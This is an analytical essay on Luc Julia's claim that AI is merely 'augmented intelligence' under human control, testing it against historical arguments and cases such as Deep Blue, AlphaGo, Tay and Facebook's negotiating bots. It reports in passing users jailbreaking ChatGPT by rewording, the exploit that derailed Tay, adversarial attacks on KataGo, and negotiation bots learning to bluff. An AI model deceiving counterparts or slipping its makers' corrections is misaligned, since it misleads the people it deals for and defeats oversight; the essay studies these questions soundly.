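# Luc Julia's case for "augmented intelligence" in place of artificial intelligence

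## What Luc Julia means by "augmented intelligence"

"Augmented intelligence" (in French, *intelligence augmentée*) is the name that Luc Julia, a French-American engineer, wants people to use instead of artificial intelligence (AI). AI ordinarily means computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as recognising speech, translating a text or playing chess. Julia has spent his career building some of these systems, but he denies that they are intelligent or that they act on their own. He sees them as tools that extend what a person can do while the person stays in charge.

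Most of Julia's early work was on ways of talking to computers. According to the career summary Groupe Renault (2021) published when it hired him, he joined the research institute SRI International in 1994 and created its Computer Human Interaction Center. In 1997 he and a friend filed the patents for what later became Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He led Siri's development teams at Apple from 2011, moved to Samsung in 2012, and became Renault's chief scientific officer in April 2021. He has since left Renault. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), a notice of French Senate committee hearings, lists him in the post in June 2025, but Infoshare's *Luc Julia*, a speaker biography for a May 2026 conference, describes it as a former job. He and the novelist Ondine Khayat wrote *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* (2019), published in English the same year as *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial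 Intelligence*. His book on the newer systems that write and draw, *IA génératives, pas créatives* (2025), has a subtitle that translates as "Artificial intelligence (still) does not exist". An English edition, *The AI Illusion*, followed in March 2026.

### A misnomer from 1956

Julia traces the trouble to a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. One of its organisers, the computer scientist John McCarthy, gets the credit for the term "artificial intelligence". The organisers conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months.

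Julia and Khayat call the use of the word "intelligence" here a sham, because it rests on "what one wishes computers could do, rather than what they can actually do". They say the meeting contributed to what became expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists, but came nowhere near simulating intelligence. A second misunderstanding came a year later with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning program loosely modeled on nerve cells. It had only tens of artificial neurons, compared with about a hundred billion neurons in a human brain, but the resemblance persuaded many people that the two were equivalent.

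This is only half convincing as an argument about a word. The Dartmouth organisers put forward a conjecture and a plan of work, and people can name a field after its aim long before they achieve it. The organisers' failure in 1956 shows that the name was ambitious, but not whether it fits any later system. To settle that, Julia needs an account of how the systems work.

Julia also has a practical reason to care, because he fears a third "AI winter", the field's term for a collapse in interest and funding. The first two came in the early 1970s and the late 1980s, when results fell far short of promises. He blames those who predict that robots will take over as much as those who promise that AI will solve everything, since both raise expectations that the research cannot meet. In the abstract of a conference talk, *There is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that such promises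 could lead people to abandon the whole field while its most useful branches were still in their infancy. He repeated the warning in January 2020 at an event that Visionary Marketing attended and reported on in *Is augmented intelligence the future of artificial intelligence?* Funding grew instead, and by 2024 *Two computer scientists, two visions*, by the technology journalist John Markoff, was describing a "gold rush" of venture capital into chatbots.

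### How the machines learn

Nearly everything now sold as AI depends on machine learning. A person supplies examples, rather than writing the rules as in ordinary programming, and a fitting procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the examples.

Julia and Khayat explain this with a program that has to tell dogs from snakes using two sensors, one for paws and one for scales. The program is trained on examples labelled "dog" or "snake", and the training determines how much weight to give each sensor. The result is called a model. Given a new dog, the model will probably answer "dog". Given a crocodile, it will divide its estimate more or less evenly between "dog" and "snake".

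Let *p* be 1 if the animal has paws and 0 if not, and let *s* record scales in the same way. The model computes a score, *z* = *ap* + *bs*, and converts it to a probability of "dog" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). It has no way to answer "neither". Training on equal numbers of dogs and snakes raises *a* and lowers *b* by the same amount, say to 4 and −4. A dog then scores 4, for a probability of 98%, and a snake scores −4, for 2%. The crocodile has both paws and scales, so the weights cancel, giving a score of 0 and a probability of exactly 50%.

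The even split also depends on how the programmer records the animals. If the input is the number of paws (four or none), the usual fitting procedure gives paws more weight than scales, and the model classifies the crocodile as a dog. Julia concludes from the example that such machines are only "parroting what they have been taught in a particular domain", which is hard to dispute for a model this small.

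Julia and Khayat write that a machine needs something like 100,000 pictures to recognise cats with 95% accuracy, while a child needs two. They conclude that brains use very different methods from the ones we program into machines. The gap is real, but the child has spent years looking at other things before seeing a first picture of a cat. A difference in method also does not by itself settle whether the result counts as intelligence.

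Deep learning is machine learning with many layers of artificial neurons, each passing its results to the next. Julia and Khayat credit its rise to the mass of data on the internet and to graphics chips, which can do thousands of small calculations at once. Nvidia opened up its graphics chips to uses other than graphics in 2006. Deep learning made possible generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request, called a prompt. A text generator learns from an enormous quantity of writing to predict which words are likely to come next, and it composes an answer by doing this repeatedly.

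Julia argues that generative AI still only recombines existing material. In his account, as summarized for language teachers in *5 Takeaways from The AI Illusion* (El Khoury, 2026), the systems find statistical patterns in what people have written and drawn, and rearrange them to suit the prompt. He explains their confident falsehoods in the same way. Training penalizes a model for answering "I don't know", so it produces something plausible, and it has no internal means of telling a true statement from a false one.

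An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with limited supervision. Developers often build one by putting a generative model in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes an instruction, such as a search query or a command to run a program. The software around it carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. Such a system can have some autonomy, meaning it can choose actions or intermediate goals that no person specified. The dog-and-snake program has no autonomy, since it gives one answer and stops. Autonomy in this sense does not imply consciousness.

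### Julia's definition

In *Artificial Intelligence is a Fantasy*, an IEN Europe interview from his Samsung years, Julia defined AI as "a mathematical and statistical tool to increase the capacity of humans". He described augmented intelligence as a tool that makes tasks faster and more pleasant, a category in which he included both robots and calculating machines. In their book, he and Khayat add that AI is there "to make decision making easier, not to make decisions for us".

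Julia pointed out in the interview that "augmented intelligence" keeps the acronym, so people can go on saying "AI". But "intelligence" now refers to the user's intelligence, which the machine adds to, rather than the machine's own.

The definition combines claims about what the systems are made of (mathematics and statistics), what they do for people, and who decides. A system can fit the first two claims but not the third. A program that scores loan applications, for example, is entirely statistical and increases what a bank can do, but it may also make the decision. Julia and Khayat know this. They put the number of automated decisions on Facebook at about 200 trillion a day, most of them as trivial as the order of items in a newsfeed, and they observe that automation is spreading to decisions that matter, such as loans.

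Julia's own house has 53 windows with motorised blinds, which he reckons save him 24 minutes a day. The system adjusts them according to the position of the sun and whether the television is on, and he told IEN Europe that it does this better than he could. The system does decide for him when to close the blinds, but he chose it and can presumably switch it off, and few people would say he had lost control of his windows.

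So the sentence about decisions has to be read more loosely to fit even the systems Julia likes. On this reading, people may hand over a decision as long as they keep control, meaning that they can in practice foresee, stop and correct what the system does. Julia tends to conflate this control with having built the system, because his main premise is that machines do only what people have designed, programmed or trained them to do.

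He has kept to this position while the technology changed. According to Visionary Marketing, he said at the 2020 talk that AI is a tool that we control, and that regulation is necessary because people do not always use machines properly. In September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT made generative AI famous, he was due to speak at a trade fair for payment and identification technology. The organiser, TRUSTECH (2024), wrote beforehand that he considers "Augmented Intelligence" the more accurate name for a set of tools that enhance human capabilities and do not function autonomously.

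In August 2026 the podcast publisher 31C (2026) introduced an interview with Julia in similar terms, though without the phrase "augmented intelligence". Julia still compares AI to a calculator and regards it as only a collection of narrow tools, each better than people at one specific thing. He now adds that AI creates nothing and that people do the creating through the prompt. This places the human contribution at the start, in the request, whereas the 2019 formula was about who makes the decision at the end. The new version fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than it fits an agent, which may take hundreds of steps after a single prompt.

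### An older idea of augmentation

The phrase has a long history. In 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote about amplifying intelligence much as a machine amplifies muscle power. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. He thought machines might well outdo people at thinking eventually, and valued the partnership for the years before then. In a 1962 report, Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later created the computer mouse, set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect", by which he meant raising people's ability to understand and solve complex problems by improving their tools together with their language, methods and training. Markoff describes Engelbart's and McCarthy's laboratories as rivals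 on either side of Stanford University, both funded by the Pentagon, one trying to extend the human mind and the other to replace it. He also notes an awkward consequence of Engelbart's approach, which is that if each person can do more, the same work needs fewer people. Engelbart treated augmentation as a goal that a computer could fail to meet, whereas Julia applies the word to all existing AI, including the kind that descends from McCarthy's work.

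### Description and recommendation

"AI is augmented intelligence" can therefore be a description, meaning that every existing AI system is a tool under human control, or a recommendation, meaning that people ought to build and use AI that way. Julia and Khayat move from the description to the recommendation in a single sentence, writing that no artificial intelligence is beyond our control and that there is just augmented intelligence, which needs fair regulation to support our own.

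Other people's arguments about whether AI is a tool have the same ambiguity. The historian Yuval Harari said on American television that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied that this view is mistaken and AI is a tool. Harari was making a claim about what the systems can do. Margaryan's reply contradicts that claim, but it is also about how people should frame AI, and a framing can be useful even where the facts don't fit it neatly.

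Because the description covers all AI, a single system in real use whose behavior people could not foresee, stop or correct would refute it. The same system would not refute the recommendation but would make it more urgent, because urging people to keep control of AI is only necessary if AI can escape that control.

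## The argument that machines do only what people design them to do

Julia's confidence that no AI can escape human control comes from his premise that machines do only what people design them to do, or the design claim for short. Julia and Khayat argue for it piecemeal, while commenting on famous machines, and state their conclusion in a few paragraphs at the end. Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

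1. People program every system to carry out a particular task, and people choose the data it learns from.
2. A system therefore cannot set itself a new task or invent anything.
3. The people who build a system can explain its decisions and change them.
4. When a system fails, the responsibility therefore lies with its designers.
5. No AI is beyond human control, and none will lead to human extinction.
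6. The real danger is that people will misuse AI, and the remedies are education and regulation that leaves researchers room to work.

Few people would dispute step 1 for the systems of 2019. Step 2 is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as a new task. Julia and Khayat allow that a robot can probably adapt to its surroundings to some extent, depending on its programming. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find the cheapest way to Lisbon, and the agent decides to write a small program that compares fares. Julia could fairly call this part of the original task. But then step 2 means only that everything the system does traces back to somebody's request, and it doesn't limit the intermediate goals the system may choose, which are what autonomy is about.

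### Four readings of the design claim

Step 1 supports step 5 less than it seems to, because "machines do only what people design them to do" can mean at least four things. It can mean that human choices caused a machine's behavior (the causal reading), that people wanted the behavior (the intention reading), that they could have predicted it (the foresight reading), or that they can stop or change it (the correction reading).

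Julia and Khayat write that if engineers collect photographs for face recognition in proportion to the American population, about 10% will show people with rather dark skin and 90% people with lighter skin, and a program that learns from them will work far better on lighter faces. The engineers' choice of photographs causes this, even if they don't want it. A careful engineer could predict it, and anyone who notices it can change the mix of photographs and retrain the program.

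Julia does not claim that machines do only what their designers intend, since he and Khayat describe the errors behind Microsoft's abusive chatbot Tay as "certainly unintentional". He also cannot claim, without exceptions, that designers foresee what their machines will do, because he and Khayat accept that self-driving cars will always meet unexpected situations and that accidents will follow. The remaining readings concern causation and correction.

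People can be responsible for damage, in the sense of having to answer and pay for it, simply because they caused it. Many legal systems make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, however careful the owner was. Blame usually also requires that a careful person would have foreseen the risk. So step 4 can hold in the first, weaker sense of responsibility even if the makers of a system had no idea what it would do.

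To show in step 5 that no AI is beyond control, Julia needs the correction reading to hold in practice and in time. Someone who lights a campfire in a dry forest is responsible for the forest fire that follows, and the fire has no will or plan of its own, but neither fact helps to put it out. The argument supports the correction reading only with step 3, that the makers can explain and change what their systems decide.

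Julia has since described a case that counts against this. In a December 2025 talk, recorded in Franklin Paris' *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives* (2025), he recalled that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, users could ask it for anything, including how to make a bomb. Its makers then blocked some questions, but users got forbidden answers by rewording their questions, which is known as jailbreaking. People still control the system in this case, because a person wants the answer and the company could withdraw the product. But the company tried to correct a specific behavior in a system it had built and only partly succeeded.

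### The person who writes the prompt

Julia's argument in 2019 was mainly about designers. Generative AI makes that harder to maintain, because the same model answers a vast number of requests its designers never saw. Julia responds that the user does the creating through the prompt.

There is some evidence that the human idea matters. In Nautilus' *AI Art Is Human Art*, a researcher described a study of how independent image generators are in the creative process. When the prompt contained a human idea, the results were comparable to those of the study's general-population group. This supports Julia on the importance of the prompt, but it does not show that the prompt accounts for all of the creation, since the person who supplied the idea did not make the picture.

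An image generator usually starts from random numbers, so the same prompt can produce a different picture each time, and the prompt cannot explain everything in the picture. Julia could reply that photographers do not draw their pictures either, yet we still call them the creators. That is a fair reply for someone who tries fifty prompts, discards most of the results and reworks the rest. It is much weaker for someone who types six words and accepts the result, as that person is more like a customer ordering a portrait. It is weaker still when the person asking contributes none of the difficult work, as when someone asks for a proof of an open conjecture. AI systems produced several such proofs in 2026.

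The prompt argument is also in tension with step 4. If the user is the creator, the user seems responsible for the result, but in 2019 Julia held the designers responsible. In the December talk he said that what we generate with AI belongs to us. He also said that many outputs come very close to existing works, and that this is why lawsuits are multiplying, such as the one *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI. But a user may never have seen the work that an output resembles, in which case the resemblance comes from the training data, which the company chose. The 2019 version of the design claim handles this case better than the new one.

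The prompt argument does not help show that people control machines either. Like the causal reading, it only identifies who started the process, though here that person is the user. An agent's user may not have wanted what the agent did and may have had no chance to stop it, even if the user "created" the result in Julia's sense.

### An argument from 1843

The claim that machines do only what people design them to do is much older than Julia. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. But she also suggested, as Vinchon (2023) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence & Creativity*, that such a machine might compose elaborate pieces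 of music. Her position was close to Julia's on generative AI, since both allow that a machine can produce impressive output but hold that a person is still the originator.

The British mathematician Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not fully worked out what his instructions would lead to. He argued that people who think a machine can never surprise them assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Turing also proposed building a simple machine and teaching it as one would a child, and he expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

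Turing's surprise refutes the foresight reading, since a person can write every instruction and still not know the result, but it does not affect the causal reading. His remark about teaching goes further. It suggests that people might build a working machine without understanding how it works, contrary to step 3 of Julia's argument.

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up the question of control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He also rejected the inference people often draw from it, that a machine must remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it at any time.

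Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he objected that this understanding may come too late. Machines act faster than people, so a machine may have finished what it is doing before we understand it. He compared this to ataxia, a nervous disorder in which the patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand up. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to people who do not know they need to press it.

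Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt from the cost of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A human choice caused this behavior, and the machine followed its instructions exactly, but the instructions were not what the owner wanted. The example is a poor illustration of machines acting too fast for people to control, because the owner had six months to notice the unsold bottles. Wiener's example of automated war is more convincing. He wrote that a machine that learned from war games might find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival, and that nobody could correct its training from experience of real wars, because enough of them would leave no one alive.

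He also cited IBM's checkers program, which could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. He concluded that such programs escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This conclusion goes too far, because the programmer could still end the game even without being able to predict the program's moves.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the program, answered him in *Science* that September. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, from Today in Science History, quotes him as writing that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what someone put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. Samuel was making nearly the same claim about design as Julia, six decades earlier, and he made it more carefully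 because he allowed for intermediate goals. But a goal can follow from my instructions without my having thought of it, and I might reject it if I had. For example, the bottle factory's piles of bottles follow from an order to maximise production.

Samuel's checkers program shows where Julia's argument is weak. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who programmed it. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but the program worked out how much each feature should count and whether it was good or bad. So it produced something Samuel had not put in, unless "putting in" includes setting up the process that found it.

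*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reports Arthur Samuel's explanation of how his checkers program could beat him. He said it won through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He expected programs to rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. To do that, people would have to understand more than the machine did, so they would remain superior. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as a brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain is wired.

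This assumes that people must understand a mind before they can build anything like one. Deep learning removed that need, because engineers can now train systems to write and reason without first having a theory of either. Samuel also told Burck that people would gain control over a mechanical brain as they came to understand it better. Anyone who shares his view should worry about a technique that produces ability without understanding.

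Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, looked back on the dispute and found Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". That seems right for the computers of the two decades in between. But Wiener had tied the danger to machines becoming more capable, and few programs of 1981 learned much or acted on their own, so those years hardly tested his prediction.

### Are neural networks black boxes?

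Samuel chose the features in his checkers program, so he could look up the weight each one ended up with. A large neural network has billions of weights, and nobody has labelled them. This is why people call such networks black boxes, meaning systems whose inputs and outputs we can see but whose workings we cannot follow. Julia and Khayat disagree. They write that "we know perfectly well how our systems function", and that the makers can get a different decision by altering the variables.

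Their example is a bank's decision on a loan. An algorithm can find the smallest change in the applicant's details that would reverse a refusal, and the bank can pass this on. Take a simple scoring rule, with money in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt

The bank approves any score of 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 15 − 8 = 7, so the bank refuses. With an income of 36, the score would be 18 − 8 = 10, and the bank would approve. Paying off 3.75 of the debt would have the same effect. The applicant now knows what to do, and many banks tell their customers less.

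But anyone who can submit trial applications can find that answer without looking inside the system, by raising the income bit by bit until the decision changes. This hardly matters for the two-term formula, because we can read the whole rule. For a large network, the result shows which change would flip one decision, but not what the network has learned or what it will do with an unusual case. If a second model followed the same formula for incomes up to 50 but refused everyone above that, the applicant on 30 would get the same explanation from both models.

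The explanation can also be true but misleading. Julia and Khayat point out that leaving ethnic origin out of the data may not remove bias, because home address is often correlated with ethnic origin in the United States. Suppose the model has learned to take off 3 points for certain neighborhoods. An applicant there with an income of 36 and a debt of 10 scores 7, and the bank can truthfully say that an income of 42 would have been enough. The bank could say just as truthfully that the applicant would have got the loan at another address. Julia and Khayat ask how to build a system that avoids this bias and call the question very important, but the smallest-change method doesn't show how to do so.

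Researchers in a field called interpretability do look inside the models, and they have made real progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps that led one of the company's Claude models to particular answers. They checked their accounts by suppressing or adding the features they had identified and watching what changed. When the model wrote rhyming verse, it often settled on the rhyming word before it began the line. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the addition, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

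The researchers wrote that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that people are right to be alarmed by this. His statement is close to the opposite of Julia's "we know perfectly well". Later tools may explain more, but Julia made his claim in 2019, when researchers had much less to work with.

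Julia's 2020 talk makes his meaning clearer. According to Visionary Marketing, he said there is no such thing as a mathematical black box, although there can be practical difficulties when a system makes calculations on millions of pieces of data. This is correct as a point about mathematics, since engineers can inspect every number in a network and repeat every step. But Wiener had already granted this in 1960, and whether people can control a machine depends on the practical difficulties.

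Julia added that it may one day take an AI to explain how another AI behaved, because the calculations will have been so fast. This concedes much of step 3, since the makers would no longer be explaining the system themselves. They would also need a reason to trust the explanation, so they would have to be able to check the explaining AI. This may still be the best approach available, but people would have to work for the control that the design claim was supposed to guarantee.

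### Responsibility, misuse and regulation

Julia and Khayat think the danger comes from people, who could build killer robots or deliberately racist chatbots. They want the law to punish severely anyone who deliberately trains a system on racist or sexist sources, and they want strict guidelines that a bot must meet before the public can use it. But they don't think the law should prescribe which sources researchers use. They warn that too much regulation leads to a "dictatorial world" and cripples innovation, and they credit the rapid progress of American research in the 1950s to an almost complete lack of regulation.

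Julia's other remedy is education, mainly for users. He says schools should teach everyone to think critically, so that biased bots and false news have less effect. He told IEN Europe that people should also ask what they give away in exchange for free online services, and that regulation can itself educate people.

Most of this is sensible whether or not the design claim is true. Punishing bad intentions deals with misuse but not with the failures that Julia himself calls unintentional. The strict guidelines could address those failures, but they fit badly with the argument that leads up to them. If designers knew perfectly well how their systems functioned, the main reason to check a well-meant chatbot before its release would be to catch carelessness. If they do not, the checks have to cover behavior that nobody planned and continue after the release.

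In the December 2025 talk, according to Franklin Paris, Julia said that AI systems that do everything make a great many errors, while specialised ones working from trusted data can be right 99% of the time. He recommended smaller, more specialised models, and hybrids that combine statistics with logical rules. This is good advice for anyone who wants to keep control, because a narrow system is easier to test and correct. It also implies that people's control depends on the kind of system they choose to build.

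## How well Julia's own examples support him

Julia and Khayat base the design claim on famous machines, and for nearly all of these the builders or official investigators published an account of what happened. Those accounts often support Julia's general point but contradict his description of how the machine worked. That is a problem for him because the design claim is about how machines work.

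### Game machines

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Julia and Khayat attribute the win to a phenomenal memory of thousands of complete games and "the different paths to victory for each configuration". They also attribute it to brute force, meaning the machine tried huge numbers of possibilities. These are two different explanations, since a machine that has stored the answer doesn't need to search for it.

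*Deep Blue* (2002), by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, supports the second explanation. Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chess chips and could examine up to about 200 million positions a second. For each move it considered the opponent's possible replies, then its own answers to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and assumed that each side would choose its best moves.

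Speed alone would not have been enough. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so looking 12 moves ahead (six by each side) means about 35^12, or 3 × 10^18, final positions. At 200 million positions a second, that would take more than 500 years. The standard shortcut is to stop examining a move as soon as it is clearly worse than one already examined. Suppose the program has found that move A leads at worst to an even game. If it then finds a reply to move B that leaves it five points behind, it can ignore the other replies to B. If the program examines moves in the best possible order, this cuts the number of final positions to roughly 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, which would take less than 20 seconds.

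Stored games played a smaller part. Deep Blue had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, a summary of 700,000 games that steered it towards moves strong players had chosen, and tables for endings with very few pieces. But 700,000 games of 80 positions each contain at most 56 million positions, while Julia and Khayat themselves put the number of possibilities in chess at 10^43 or more. Kasparov and Deep Blue would have reached positions that weren't in the stored games early on.

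The error matters little for the design claim, because Deep Blue fits the claim better than any other machine on Julia's list. It scored positions using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and the team set most of their values by hand. Julia is also right that it made no significant use of machine learning. Even so, the team could not predict its moves. Campbell later told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug made it play a random move in the first game, but the team was able to find and fix the bug.

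Julia and Khayat give a similar account of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They describe the system behind it, DeepQA, as a huge database of questions and answers, and credit the win to memory and calculating power. *Building Watson* (2010), by David Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM, describes a more elaborate system, which generated many candidate answers, gathered evidence for each, scored the evidence by more than 100 techniques and used machine learning to decide how much to trust each score. Julia could reply that this is still just knowledge processing, and a good example would be the final round of the first game, where Watson answered "Toronto" in the category of US cities.

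AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, is harder for Julia to explain. Julia and Khayat correctly say that Go has far too many possibilities for brute force, and they describe the training accurately. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), David Silver and colleagues reported that one network learned from about 30 million positions in 160,000 human games to predict the next move, and was right 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned from games of self-play to estimate who was winning, and AlphaGo chose its moves with a search that used both networks.

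Julia and Khayat write that the result was a program that won with methods and strategies that were "not at all human". Ten pages later they say that such programs invent nothing. The best-known counterexample is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played at that stage. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000. Commentators at first thought it might be a mistake, but it turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game and the match, 4–1.

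AlphaGo invented a move, if inventing means finding something good that nobody had taught you. Julia could object that it only placed a stone, within rules and towards a goal that people had set, but the same is true of human Go masters, and people credit them with inventing new moves. If inventing means setting yourself a new task, neither AlphaGo nor a human player invents anything at the board.

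DeepMind removed the human examples with AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in October 2017. It started with the rules and random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later came to prefer some new variations. Julia and Khayat do not discuss it, although it appeared more than a year before their book. Their statement that programs work from "the data we have chosen to feed them" does not fit AlphaGo Zero, because its data came from its own games. People's choices still caused everything it did, since DeepMind wrote the learning procedure and set the goal of winning. But DeepMind could not have supplied the strategy, because nobody knew it.

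Later work on Go partly supports Julia. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a free program built on similar principles to AlphaGo Zero. This opponent won more than 97% of its games, often by getting KataGo to ignore a threat to a large ring of stones that a decent amateur would have noticed. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. This is consistent with Julia's view that such programs lack anything like general understanding, but not with his view that their makers know how to change them. After KataGo's developers trained it on the losing positions, some of the same researchers reported in 2024 that new attacks still beat it.

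Julia's other point about Go is that the machine wasted energy. In his January 2020 talk, according to Visionary Marketing, he said that AlphaGo ran on 2,000 computers and used 440 kWh, while a human brain needs only 20 watts. The first figure measures energy and the second power, but over a five-hour game a brain uses 0.1 kWh, so the machine would have used about 4,400 times as much energy. The gap was real, but it was already narrowing by the time of his talk. AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the version that beat Lee had needed 48. Energy use also has no bearing on whether people control a machine.

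### Chatbots

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it after 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Julia and Khayat write that Microsoft "has never commented on the reasons". They guess that Microsoft trained Tay on conversations from the American South of the 1950s, or that a "repeat after me" function, which added users' messages to the bot's own material, had too much influence.

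Microsoft did comment within days. In *Learning from Tay's Introduction*, dated 25 March 2016, Peter Lee, then a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that a group of users had exploited a vulnerability in Tay in a coordinated attack. He said Microsoft had tested Tay with many kinds of users and prepared for many types of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not explain the vulnerability in detail. Journalists found that users could tell Tay to repeat offensive sentences, which supports Julia's second guess. Nothing in Lee's statement supports the first. According to its website, Tay drew mainly on anonymised public data, along with material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

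By 2020 Julia was presenting the unsupported guess as a fact. Visionary Marketing reports him saying that Tay had two faults. One was a database of millions of calls between Americans and the makers of their washing machines, transcribed since the 1950s. The other was that Tay adapted too readily to the people it talked to, which he said was easy to correct by turning down an "instability factor". If it had been that easy, Microsoft would presumably have corrected it and put Tay back online. Instead Tay reappeared once, by accident, at the end of March, and misbehaved again. Its successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion.

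Julia would have done better to use the real explanation. Lee accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility, as Julia thinks designers should. But according to his statement, Microsoft had tried to foresee abuse and failed. It had reason to be confident, because its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users and had caused no comparable scandal. People did keep control in the sense that Microsoft could switch Tay off, but it did so only after Tay had posted more than 90,000 messages.

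In the same talk, Julia used Apple's credit card as an example of biased data, saying it gave women 50% less credit than men with the same income and profile. Some customers had made similar accusations in November 2019. The New York State Department of Financial Services then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in March 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination against women. Julia could not have known this in January 2020, but he presented an unresolved accusation as fact, much as he did with Tay.

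The example of Facebook's negotiating chatbots supports Julia better. In summer 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm because the bots had invented a language and become uncontrollable. Julia and Khayat call this a legend, and they are right. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained at the time that the team had changed the parameters of an experiment, as researchers do every day.

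But Julia's version of the experiment is also wrong. Julia and Khayat say that the bots had different training databases of around 5,000 sentences, could not complete the negotiation and quickly lost interest in each other. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech described bots trained on the same 5,808 human dialogues, each a whole negotiation. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player valued the items differently, didn't know the other's values, and could score up to 10 points. When the bots played each other, they reached a deal in about nine games out of ten.

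The bots first learned to imitate human dialogues. Then they practised against each other, and the training reinforced whatever had led to a high score. When both bots learned at once, their messages drifted away from English because the score depended only on the deal. The researchers prevented this by keeping one bot fixed while the other learned, and by returning regularly to the human dialogues. The drift had an ordinary cause and the researchers corrected it with little trouble, so the example strongly supports the correction reading of the design claim.

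Lewis and colleagues also reported, though Julia leaves this out, that some bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later as a concession. For example, a bot that values two hats at 5 points each and three balls at nothing could ask for everything, then "compromise" by handing over the balls and still get all 10 points. The researchers wrote that the bots had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design". Some of the people in the dialogues may have bluffed too, so the bots may have had examples to copy. But nobody had told the bots to bluff, and the training rewarded bluffing because it worked.

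The bluffing does not contradict Julia's claim that a system cannot set itself a new task, since it served the task of getting a good deal. But a person who sends a bot to negotiate may care a great deal whether it lies.

### Driverless cars

Julia's 2020 talk resolves most of the apparent conflict between his published views on driverless cars. The headline of Colombain (2019), *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais*, an item for the French broadcaster franceinfo, has him saying that the autonomous car will never exist. Yet Julia and Khayat write that such cars will eventually save tens of thousands of lives, and Julia adds that he would sooner trust his children to one than let them drive themselves. In the talk, as quoted by Visionary Marketing, he ruled out only one kind of autonomous car, saying that "the level five self-driving car will never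 exist".

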